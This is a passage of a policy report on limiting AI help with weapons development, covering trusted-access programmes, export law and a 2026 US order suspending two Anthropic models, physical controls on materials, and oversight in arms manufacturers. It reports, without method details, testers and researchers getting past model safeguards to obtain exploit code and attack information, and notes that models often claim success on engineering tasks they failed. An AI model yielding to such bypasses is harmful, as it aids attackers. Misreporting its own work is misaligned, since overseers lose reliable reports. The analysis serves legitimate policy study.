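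Anthropic has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* explains how customers can apply for the cybersecurity programme, even if they use Claude through a cloud provider or another company's coding tool. Anthropic also releases the same model in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1, which is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has a different level of safeguards.

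Google is giving more access to trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners. Its safety framework classes this access as "low-risk" restricted releases rather than public deployments, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports that the partners will use the models to help design vaccines and other countermeasures. Google is also adapting its watermarking system so that companies that make DNA to order could recognise risky AI-designed sequences. A safeguard in the model would then help companies outside the AI developer at the point where a design becomes a physical product.

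These programmes partly answer the complaint that safeguards obstruct legitimate work, which the companies accept. In *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, Anthropic warns customers that its filters may occasionally block legitimate requests. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. Under Anthropic's policy, running into a block isn't in itself a violation, and OpenAI lets users appeal against enforcement decisions.

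Engineers have fewer options than biologists, however. The trusted-access programmes described here are for biology and cybersecurity, so an engineer whose lawful work resembles weapons development would have to negotiate an individual exception. The rules may also restrict people whose work has nothing to do with weapons. Read literally, Anthropic's ban on developing explosives would cover someone who designs blasting charges for quarries.

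Extending trusted access to engineering would help, but the design of the programme would matter a great deal. A large aerospace company can easily appoint someone to oversee access and run background checks, but a start-up with two employees probably can't, and a hobbyist has no institution to vouch for them. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme is a better model for these users because it checks the individual. An engineering programme based on it would still need some way to check the project, because verifying someone's identity doesn't show what their drone is for.

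### Bans, shared warnings and trust

When Anthropic says it disrupted a weapons operation, it means it banned every account it could link to the people involved. A ban ends the model's help but can't take back what the user has already obtained. The group in Yemen, for example, had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline, without Claude. Banned users may also open new accounts.

When someone uses several companies' models, each company sees only part of the work, so it helps if the companies share what they find. Anthropic says it alerted other AI companies when it found weapons developers also using their platforms, and that it gave information to public authorities where appropriate. Such a warning can let another company find a user whose requests looked innocent on their own. But these warnings depend largely on the first company's willingness to share. Anthropic promises in its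 usage policy to report child sexual abuse material to the authorities, but makes no such promise in the section on weapons.

The public has to take much of this on trust. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is fair, although an anonymous post carries little authority. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents in its biology cases, and outsiders can't read the conversations behind its weapons cases. The company also has a commercial interest in appearing powerful and vigilant.

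However, the reports contain much that is embarrassing for Anthropic. The company says that its safeguards failed to block some of the rocket developers' requests, and that Claude wrote much of the code for a service that used more permissive models for requests Claude would refuse. A company that only wanted to advertise its safety work would probably have left this out. The admissions make the individual cases more believable, but they don't show how many weapons projects Anthropic failed to find.

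NNSA's role in the nuclear classifier suggests a partial remedy. NNSA, an outside body with its own expertise, checked the labels, and auditors could do the same with a sample of real conversations, including some that the company had not flagged. This would show customers' conversations to another organisation, so better verification would involve some loss of privacy.

Independent testing indicates that the safeguards are imperfect. In spring 2026, government testers got past the protections of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

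A safeguard that some people can defeat may still be worth having. It can push users towards less capable models. Anthropic reports that its classifiers confined one researcher working on dangerous bird flu strains to its weakest models, and estimates that this limited the uplift. A block can also alert investigators. Anthropic discovered the virologists' covert platform because someone looked into who had sent a single grant application that its classifier had blocked.

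## The case for licensing AI models and outputs as exports

AI companies largely write their own rules on weapons work. Export law would give more of that power to governments, which already decide who may receive missile drawings and can punish anyone who sends them abroad without a licence. Much of this law is already in force, and it covers information as well as goods, whether that information comes from a person or an AI model.

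### Arms, dual-use goods and the Wassenaar lists

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the defence articles on the US Munitions List and the technical data needed to design, develop, produce or operate them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods, software and technology.

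The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of items to control, and each country applies them through its own law. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, describes two tests that keep these lists from covering all of engineering. Information about a listed product counts as controlled technology only if it is "required" to reach the performance the list specifies. Software is controlled if the list names it, or if someone "specially designed or modified" it to develop, produce or use a listed item.

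If a control list covered only drones above a certain range, an explanation of how drones stay level would not be "required" technology, because it applies to every drone, but information on how to reach the longer range might be. The tests work best on specialised products, and less well on a general chatbot designed for many different uses. SIPRI points out that many arms producers gather and label their own training data, which makes it easier to tell whether the resulting model is "specially designed" for a weapon.

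Catch-all controls partly fill this gap by requiring a licence based on the end use or end user, even when the item isn't on a control list. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EAR's catch-all controls cover work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and certain drones. The controls apply when the exporter knows of such a use, and awareness of a "high probability" counts as knowledge. Exporters can't avoid the licence requirement by choosing not to learn the facts, and they must resolve any warning signs before going ahead. BIS can also notify a company that a particular transaction needs a licence by sending an "is informed" letter.

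Other rules restrict what people do, whatever technology they use. CSET notes that the EAR bar US persons, including companies, from supporting these weapons programmes anywhere, even with foreign or freely available technology. ITAR also bars Americans from helping a foreign person develop a defence article without authorisation.

For AI companies, the catch-all controls may matter more than the lists. A drone autopilot may not be on any list, but exporting it can require a license once the company has good reason to think that a customer abroad is fitting it to a rocket. An AI company that reviews customer accounts could therefore learn things that the law obliges it to act on.

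However, export law leaves a large gap, because it generally doesn't apply when everything happens inside the United States and no foreign person is involved. An American who builds a weapon in a garage can get help from an American model without anyone exporting anything. But under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

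### Weights, access and answers

A government could control a model's weights (its parameters), access to the running model, or single answers. These controls affect different people.

| Object of control | What the control could stop | What it would miss or catch by mistake | US legal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copying a closed model abroad | Misses foreign users of a hosted model | No specific entry on the control list |
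| Access | All use by foreign persons | Catches a huge amount of harmless use | Disputed |
| Single answers | Release of specific weapons information | Misses whatever the company fails to recognise | Existing definitions probably apply, but the details are unsettled |

The government tried controlling weights first. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned chips but also put some model weights on the control list. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) says the entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before many of its requirements were to apply, BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS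 formally removed the entry for weights in November 2026.

The rule would have done little about design assistance even if BIS had enforced it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that a hosted model's weights never leave the company's servers, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign employees but not ordinary users. Some of those employees may be best able to fix a safety problem. The rule also left out open-weight models.

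### One answer, step by step

If a user abroad describes a particular guided missile to a hosted American model and asks for help with its guidance, the model may reply with calculations adapted to that missile. Whether this reply is an illegal export depends on four questions, which Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* discusses in detail.

The law probably controls the information if the missile is on the US Munitions List. The definition of technical data depends on what the information is for, and calculations for one missile's guidance are needed to develop that missile. A general lesson on how guidance works would be much less likely to count as technical data. If the user had asked about a civilian drone, the EAR would apply, and the company would have to work out whether the answer was "required" for a listed item. If it was not, a catch-all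 control could still apply.

The EAR and ITAR both exclude public information, but they define it differently. The EAR exclude anything "published", which includes information on unrestricted websites. ITAR's "public domain" depends on specified channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and certain university research. A web page that meets the EAR's standard may therefore fail ITAR's.

The reply in this example is probably not public under either definition. The facts behind it may all be in print, but the model has combined and adapted them for one missile, which raises the compilation problem again. Sending the result to one user doesn't publish it. The company would have a much better case if the model had only repeated a page from a library book, since that page was already public.

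Just Security argues that the most defensible choice of exporter is the company that developed the model and gave the user access. That company decides what safeguards to install and whom to admit, while the user is the recipient and so can't be the exporter. Civil liability for export violations is strict, meaning it doesn't depend on intent, so a company would not automatically be excused because a user had tricked its model. The argument is less clear when one company develops a model and another, such as a cloud provider, sells access to it.

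Licensing requirements can depend on the recipient's nationality and location. The same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. An AI company often can't be sure of either for a given user.

If the user is in a place where exporting the output requires a licence, the company has probably made an unlicensed export, even if no employee read the conversation. This reading of the rules is untested. Officials wrote them for people who send known documents to known recipients.

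### The Law Reform Institute's test

The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote the Just Security article, tested whether this problem already exists. The researchers worked with an ITAR expert who had analysed for the State Department whether particular items fell under the regulations. They asked publicly available models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several categories of defence article. They did not try to get around any safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category.

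The test shows that the legal problem is real, but not how dangerous the answers were. The researchers didn't measure how often each model produced such information, and nobody built the items to check whether the answers were right. That is a serious limitation, because models often report success on engineering jobs they have failed. The Institute also withheld the categories to avoid giving readers a guide to evading ITAR. This is a sensible precaution, but the Munitions List ranges from protective equipment to missiles, so outsiders can't tell whether the models revealed anything important.

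ITAR also defines technical data mostly by whether the information is specific to a defence article and whether it is public, rather than by how dangerous it is. The information doesn't have to be complete, so an AI company could break the law with an answer that barely helps the user. It could also stay within the law while supplying civilian drone software that helps an armed group a great deal.

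### Why companies can't simply comply

The Institute argues that AI companies have no good way to follow these rules. Classifying a single piece of information usually takes an expert hours. A model would have to do it within seconds, without reliable information about who was asking, and determine whether its answer had already been published.

It would be simpler for companies to block their models from answering questions in whole fields, but the two export control regimes cover so much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and computing that the models would become far less useful for ordinary research and business. US companies would also become less competitive with Chinese companies that have no comparable restrictions. If US companies do nothing, they risk breaking the law every time a model gives controlled information to someone who isn't authorized to receive it.

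This is a strong argument against demanding perfect compliance, but companies could still do a good deal. Identity checks would supply some of the missing facts about the recipient. Classifiers built with a government agency, like Anthropic's nuclear classifier, could cover some of the most sensitive subjects. The Institute favours a similar approach, with strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for broad dual-use categories. It also wants officials to consider whether foreign models offer the same help.

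The legal risk of doing nothing is harder to judge because it depends on whether the AI company is the exporter. Neither the State Department nor BIS had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs when the Institute wrote. Applying for a licence for every doubtful answer would be impractical, since the user would have left long before an official replied.

### The June 2026 order

When the US government first used export controls to restrict access to AI models, it applied them to two entire models rather than to individual answers.

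Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, one model with two levels of safeguards, on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version, only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

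The two sides disagree about what happened next. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release and resorted to export controls when that failed. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the letter didn't explain the concern in any detail. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

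The order arrived at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June as an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before Anthropic could export either model or release it to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited:

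- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A provision of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. That weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. They asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process for controlling an emerging technology (Office of Rep.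 Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

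Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic doesn't keep these promises or circumstances change. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also wrongly flags more routine coding work.

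The dispute was about finding and exploiting software flaws, not designing weapons. When Sacks spoke of a "cyber weapon", he meant code, and neither side's public account involved help with missiles, drones or explosives. Lutnick named military-intelligence users, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter didn't explain which of their activities the models would assist. The episode therefore offers evidence about how export controls on AI work in practice, but hardly any about whether they would keep weapons designs from foreign programmes.

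The shutdown also may not have denied attackers much. Anthropic tested other models on the one exploit in the Amazon report, and all of them could reproduce it, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the security experts who signed the open letter supported its position.

### Is access an export?

A user of a hosted model never sees the weights or the source code. For years, BIS treated this kind of remote use as outside export law. Mayer Brown cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that the industry has relied on and that were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked the power to control it. The bill is only modest evidence about existing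 law, because legislatures sometimes pass bills to remove doubt.

The deemed export rule doesn't fit easily either. It covers the "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce might reply that access can become possession through distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

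Harvard Law Review's answer draws on older software controls. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot one.

Commerce would have a better argument if it relied on the model's answers. Rozenshtein points out that an answer containing information needed to develop or use a controlled item is arguably technology under the EAR, and the user plainly receives it. But Commerce would then have to name the controlled items it was worried about, which the letter didn't do. It would also have to justify blocking every answer to stop a few, and that depends on how badly the safeguards had failed, which was the point in dispute.

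The critics seem to have the better reading of the existing rules on access, but no court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside (The Next Web, 2026). The company's main argument is that the government exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). There appears to have been no ruling by early December, and since Commerce has withdrawn the order, the case may end without one, much as the Progressive case did.

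### What has changed since June

Commerce has signaled that it could send another letter. At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that companies now know about the "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the president's 2 June executive order (S&P Global, 2026). That order set up a voluntary system in which developers can show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler also said that the June letter had gone out without a review by other departments, and that the law didn't require one.

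"Is informed" letters weaken one of the main arguments for export control, that public officials are more accountable than a company. Such a letter goes privately to one company and takes effect at once, and the government can withdraw it on terms it negotiates with that company. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States lacks both a standard process for evaluating security risks in frontier models and proportionate remedies for them. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with clear procedures.

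BIS issued a general rule on remote access in November 2026, but it covers advanced chips and servers (BIS, 2026). It mainly concerns companies headquartered in China, Macau and other places under US arms embargoes that rent computing power in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with computing power above a set threshold. The licence requirement is for the chips, so the rule doesn't settle whether using a hosted model is an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has narrowed but not entirely overturned its old position on remote access.

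The "is informed" letter would probably be more useful against weapons work if BIS aimed it at a customer instead of a model. Suppose an intelligence agency learned that a missile programme was using a front company to buy AI services. BIS could tell every US AI company that serving this customer requires a licence, and then refuse to grant one. Other foreign users would keep their access, and nobody would have to decide whether each answer was technical data. BIS would still need to show that the service itself falls under its rules, but its power over US persons' support for missile programmes looks like a firmer basis than the deemed export rule. Such a letter would do nothing about a programme that nobody had identified, or one that used an open-weight model.

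## The case for controlling materials, machines and tests

AI companies and export officials both try to control information, which is easy to copy and very hard to take back. People who favour physical controls think this is the wrong place to start. A weapon needs scarce materials, precise machines, people with practised skills and usually a test that others can see, and a design supplies none of these. The Livermore physicists had a credible bomb design in 1967 but were far from having the nuclear material to build it.

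The main advantage of physical controls is that they apply wherever the buyer's knowledge came from. A supplier who refuses to sell a chemical stops someone who learned about it from a textbook, a retired weapons scientist or an open-weight model that no company can monitor. The supplier doesn't have to read anyone's conversations, and goods are easier to track than files. The Centre for Future Generations points out that most existing controls were developed for physical items because weapons development has historically depended on them.

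### What written instructions leave out

The case relies heavily on tacit knowledge, the practised skill that written instructions don't fully convey. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. The best-known study of it in weapons work is MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The two Edinburgh researchers studied the history of the countries that had built the bomb and interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore.

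The study's most striking evidence comes from attempts to copy the atomic bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the study, recounts that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet designers set out to copy it. They had some of Europe's best physicists and Stalin's full backing, but took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also tried to copy the bomb, with scientists who had worked on it, but it too took longer than the Americans had and produced a significantly different design.

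Much of the Soviet delay came from having to build a plutonium industry in a country the war had wrecked, so the need for tacit knowledge doesn't fully explain the four years. This hardly affects the case for physical control, since Fuchs's papers could supply neither the plutonium nor the skill.

Livermore opened in 1952 as the United States' second weapons laboratory, and its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written down. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, that their first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to knock down the tower holding the device. The designers had also insisted on unfamiliar designs and materials, which must explain part of the failure. Dennis also cites press reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two weapons. The gift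 apparently did little to speed up the Pakistani programme.

Simulation had not replaced experience, at least in the 1990s. Nuclear weapons designers insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that their computer programs, some of them a million lines long, still required human judgement. The United States then had a few dozen fully experienced designers, and Dennis estimates that training one takes about ten years. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could in a qualified sense be "uninvented" if the last designers died without training successors. But they did not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly.

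Dennis's own conclusion is more modest, and probably the one to rely on. A programme without tacit knowledge fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer, but it doesn't necessarily stop. The delay gives other governments time to notice the programme and respond.

Biological weapons depend on this kind of skill at least as much. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, examined the former American and Soviet programmes as well as smaller ones, including South Africa's. In all of them, success required more than the right information and experts. It also depended on how managers organised the work and whether people in different parts of the programme could learn from one another. Secrecy made such learning harder, because a covert programme has to restrict who talks to whom. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, draws on extensive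 interviews with people from the American and Soviet-era programmes and finds that such programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The same argument applies to terrorists, and the main evidence comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had also spent the previous five years trying to make biological weapons. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) reconstructed both efforts in *Aum Shinrikyo*, largely through interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders, some of them on death row.

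Aum had advantages that most terrorists lack. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in virology. The cult released large quantities of material in Tokyo on several occasions, apparently without harming anybody. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, says the most likely explanation is that the cult never had a dangerous strain. Bleek thinks several other obstacles would probably have defeated it anyway, including the virologist's lack of practical experience with bacteria.

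The chemical programme did kill people, which limits the argument from tacit knowledge. At the study's launch, covered in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explained that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas an appropriately trained chemist can follow a recipe. So for chemical weapons, a few trained people with written knowledge may be enough, if they can get the ingredients.

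Aum's history is also good evidence for physical controls, though physical traces help only if the authorities examine them. The cult avoided ordering from legitimate collections of bacteria, apparently because it feared that investigators could trace the order, and had to rely on worse sources. When police arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police knew nothing about the weapons. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell and a strange substance falling from one of the cult's buildings. Officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

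### Chemicals and machine tools

Explosives precursors are chemicals with everyday uses that people can also turn into homemade explosives. The European Union's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019) has governed their sale since February 2021. Members of the public may buy or possess the restricted ones only if their country issues licences and grants them one. Before granting a licence, officials must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker version would do, and whether the applicant has a criminal record.

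Businesses don't need a licence, but the seller has to check them. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019), the seller asks for identification, the buyer's trade and the intended use, then judges whether the use fits the trade. A regular customer goes through this once a year unless an order differs significantly from earlier ones. Sellers keep the records for 18 months. Sellers and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours, even if they refused it.

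The law specifies what the seller must check, as it does for banks. A chemical supplier's judgement is also easier than an AI company's, because a hairdresser who orders a drum of a chemical no salon uses stands out far more than an engineer who asks about control software.

The regulation replaced a weaker one from 2013. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) gave three reasons: criminals were shopping in the more lenient member states or online, companies could buy chemicals they had no professional need for, and terrorists were developing new recipes partly to get around the restrictions. New recipes will remain a problem as long as the rules rely on a list of chemicals. The Commission began another revision in July 2024, which may extend the rules to more chemicals, and consulted on it until June 2025. Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff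 (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that tracks EU legislation, lists the revision as still in preparation. The 2019 rules apply until a new text passes.

Machine tools are harder to control because a factory can use one for decades and then sell it. King's College London's *Export control violation by Japanese machine tool manufacturer* (2015) notes that some tools are much more useful than others for making nuclear or missile parts, so export lists single out the more precise ones. A Japanese builder needs a licence from the trade ministry, METI, to export such a machine. In *Export control*, the manufacturer DMG MORI describes its own procedures, which include a further check before shipment and an internal committee that decides cases where staff suspect a military use. The company says it now applies the same procedures to machines it builds in the United States, Europe, China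 and India.

Unusually, Japan's controls on machine tools continue after the sale. Buyers give METI written assurances about how they will use a machine, and these apply until they wear it out or scrap it, according to the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (2024). They also have to contact the supplier before reselling it. Many machines contain a relocation detector. *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), a leaflet from the association, warns owners that the machine will not run if someone moves it or subjects it to excessive vibration. DMG MORI fits a GPS-based version to every machine, partly to catch resales after an owner goes bankrupt. The association adds that an owner who breaks an assurance may lose servicing, even for machines not involved in the violation.

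A toolmaker keeps some power over its product for years, much as an AI company does over a hosted model. The detectors don't help control older machines that lack them. Japan tightened its licensing rules in October 2025 by strengthening its catch-all controls, according to *Deemed Export Controls Clarified and Machine-Tool Export Compliance* (Hamamoto, 2026), a column from a compliance vendor.

### DNA orders and weapons tests

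Some companies make DNA to order, and a biologist who wants a gene can send them the sequence as a text file. Companies that screen orders compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a specialist reviews any match. They also check that the customer exists and has a plausible reason to want the material. Screening takes place just before the design becomes physical material, so it can catch dangerous designs from any source, including an AI model. But the comparison works best on sequences that resemble known ones. AI tools can now design sequences that do not, and Google's planned watermarks might help to fill this gap.

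Screening has weaker legal backing than the chemical rules. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The order did not make screening mandatory for privately funded buyers and sellers. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening mandatory in the EU. A determined buyer will look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so gaps between countries' rules matter more than they do for heavy goods that have to cross a border.

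Testing is the only stage that other countries can often observe without anyone's cooperation. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch, and seismometers pick up underground nuclear explosions. The legal rules on testing are patchy. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, although its worldwide sensor network already operates. The Hague Code of Conduct, which asks states to announce missile launches in advance, is voluntary. UN Security Council resolutions forbid North Korea to launch ballistic missiles, but it continues to launch them.

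Governments can learn about a programme by observing it, but they must still decide what to do. Observation can reveal a programme well before any test. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that US intelligence followed South Africa's nuclear programme in reasonable detail, even though it was small and covert.

### Where the bottlenecks have gone

These arguments are most convincing for nuclear weapons, but much of today's weapons work is nothing like building one. The table gives a rough comparison.

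| Weapon | Scarce materials | Special machines | Practised skill | Visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb | Yes | Yes | Very high | Yes, if the maker tests it |
| Long-range missile | Some | Yes | High | Yes |
| Biological weapon | Dangerous strains | Few | High | Rarely |
| Chemical weapon | Controlled ingredients | Some | Moderate, for a trained chemist | Rarely |
| Armed commercial drone | Only the explosive | No | Moderate, much of it in software | Looks like any other flight |
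| 3D-printed firearm | Only the ammunition | A printer or small milling machine | Low to moderate | No |

Cheap drones are the biggest problem for the argument. Shops sell them in enormous numbers and cannot tell which buyers will attach bombs, so DJI's products have ended up on battlefields despite the company's objections. Turning such a drone into a guided weapon takes mostly code, which does not pass through customs. American start-ups that build missiles with car chips have shown that even professional arms makers can do without many specialised parts. As more of a weapon's performance comes from software, controls on materials restrict less of it.

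For printed guns, some European officials have already reached the opposite conclusion and focused on blueprints. The Council of the European Union's *Combating firearms trafficking and other firearms-related offences* (2026), a draft directive that ministers approved on 4 December as their negotiating position, calls blueprints "an essential prerequisite" for making firearms with printers and computer-controlled milling machines. It describes such manufacturing as an increasingly important source of guns for organised crime and terrorism. Because the machines are too common to restrict, the blueprint seems the scarcer input, even though it is pure information.

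Defenders of physical control can reply that every weapon in the table still needs something regulated. A drone needs an explosive to do much damage, for example, and a gun needs ammunition. The European Commission took a similar position in its counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026, which lists drones and 3D-printed weapons among terrorists' new means of attack and calls for further restrictions on access to such means. The argument is strong when attackers are in countries with working police and law-abiding chemical suppliers. It is much weaker for an armed group in a war zone that can easily find explosives but lacks accurate guidance. The rocket developers in northern Yemen were in roughly that position.

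### Can AI teach practical skill?

The harder challenge is that some of what looks like tacit knowledge may only be knowledge that nobody had written down for that particular user. When an experiment fails, the user can now describe the failure to an AI model, or send it a photograph or test data, and ask what went wrong, as the Yemeni group did.

This objection has some historical support. Dennis describes how PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built most of that skill into a machine that anyone with a little training can run. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a largely favourable summary of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, disagrees with it on this point and doubts that the barriers will hold as biotechnology advances.

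AI might also ease the organisational problem. Covert programmes suffer because their members can't talk freely, but the copies of Claude that stood in for the Yemeni group's engineers could share everything without adding anyone who might talk to the police. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied programmes staffed only by people, so the historical record can't show how much this helps.

An AI model coaching a beginner has only the beginner's reports to work from, and beginners often miss the detail that matters, such as a slight change of colour or an odd vibration in a machine. Advice about a failed step also doesn't supply the practice needed to do it properly. In software the user can paste in the whole error message, so coaching should work far better there than at a laboratory bench. This suggests that AI lowers the barrier of tacit knowledge unevenly, and fastest for the weapons that already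 escape material controls. Experiments are needed to measure how much it helps in practice, and their results can become outdated with each new generation of models.

Even much better coaching won't produce enriched uranium or obtain a restricted chemical from a careful supplier. But it could shorten the delay that, according to Dennis, is the main way the need for tacit knowledge benefits everyone else. A programme that needs two failed launches instead of ten gives satellites fewer chances to detect it and governments less time to respond.

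Physical controls also do little against misuse or error inside a licensed manufacturer, which already has lawful access to the explosives, machine tools and test range. If an AI model introduces a dangerous mistake into a missile's software there, no supplier or customs officer could notice it.

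## The case for oversight inside licensed arms manufacturers

A government that buys weapons usually has a contractual right to inspect their production. The standard inspection clause in US fixed-price supply contracts lets officials inspect and test the goods during manufacture where practicable, and requires the contractor to keep inspection records and make them available. The government can reject goods that don't meet the contract. AI companies and customs officers have no comparable access to a weapons project.

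Supporters want oversight to begin with licensed manufacturers because it is easiest there. The government already knows who the manufacturer is and what it is building, so nobody has to guess a user's purpose from the text of a request, which AI companies' classifiers struggle to do. The government's soldiers will also depend on the weapon, so it has a strong interest in catching mistakes. This oversight would not reach unlicensed producers, but it would cover a great deal of weapons work, since some licensed manufacturers now use AI on a very large scale.

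### AI in arms factories

The best-documented example is Lockheed Martin, the world's largest arms company by sales. Lockheed Martin's *Astris AI*, an article about the subsidiary that sells its AI tools, says that 75,000 employees use the company's internal chatbot and that staff have built more than 16,000 AI agents since the start of 2025. Employees use AI in engineering and the supply chain as well as in finance and business development. The reporter Harriet Jones gives newer figures of more than 80,000 users and about 20,000 agents.

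These numbers are a poor measure of how much AI influences the weapons themselves, because an agent that sorts invoices counts the same as one that redesigns a missile part. Lockheed said in March 2026 that it was quadrupling production of "critical munitions" but declined to say how it was using AI in that effort, according to Hartford Business Journal's *Shelton hub helps defense giant Lockheed Martin deploy AI*.

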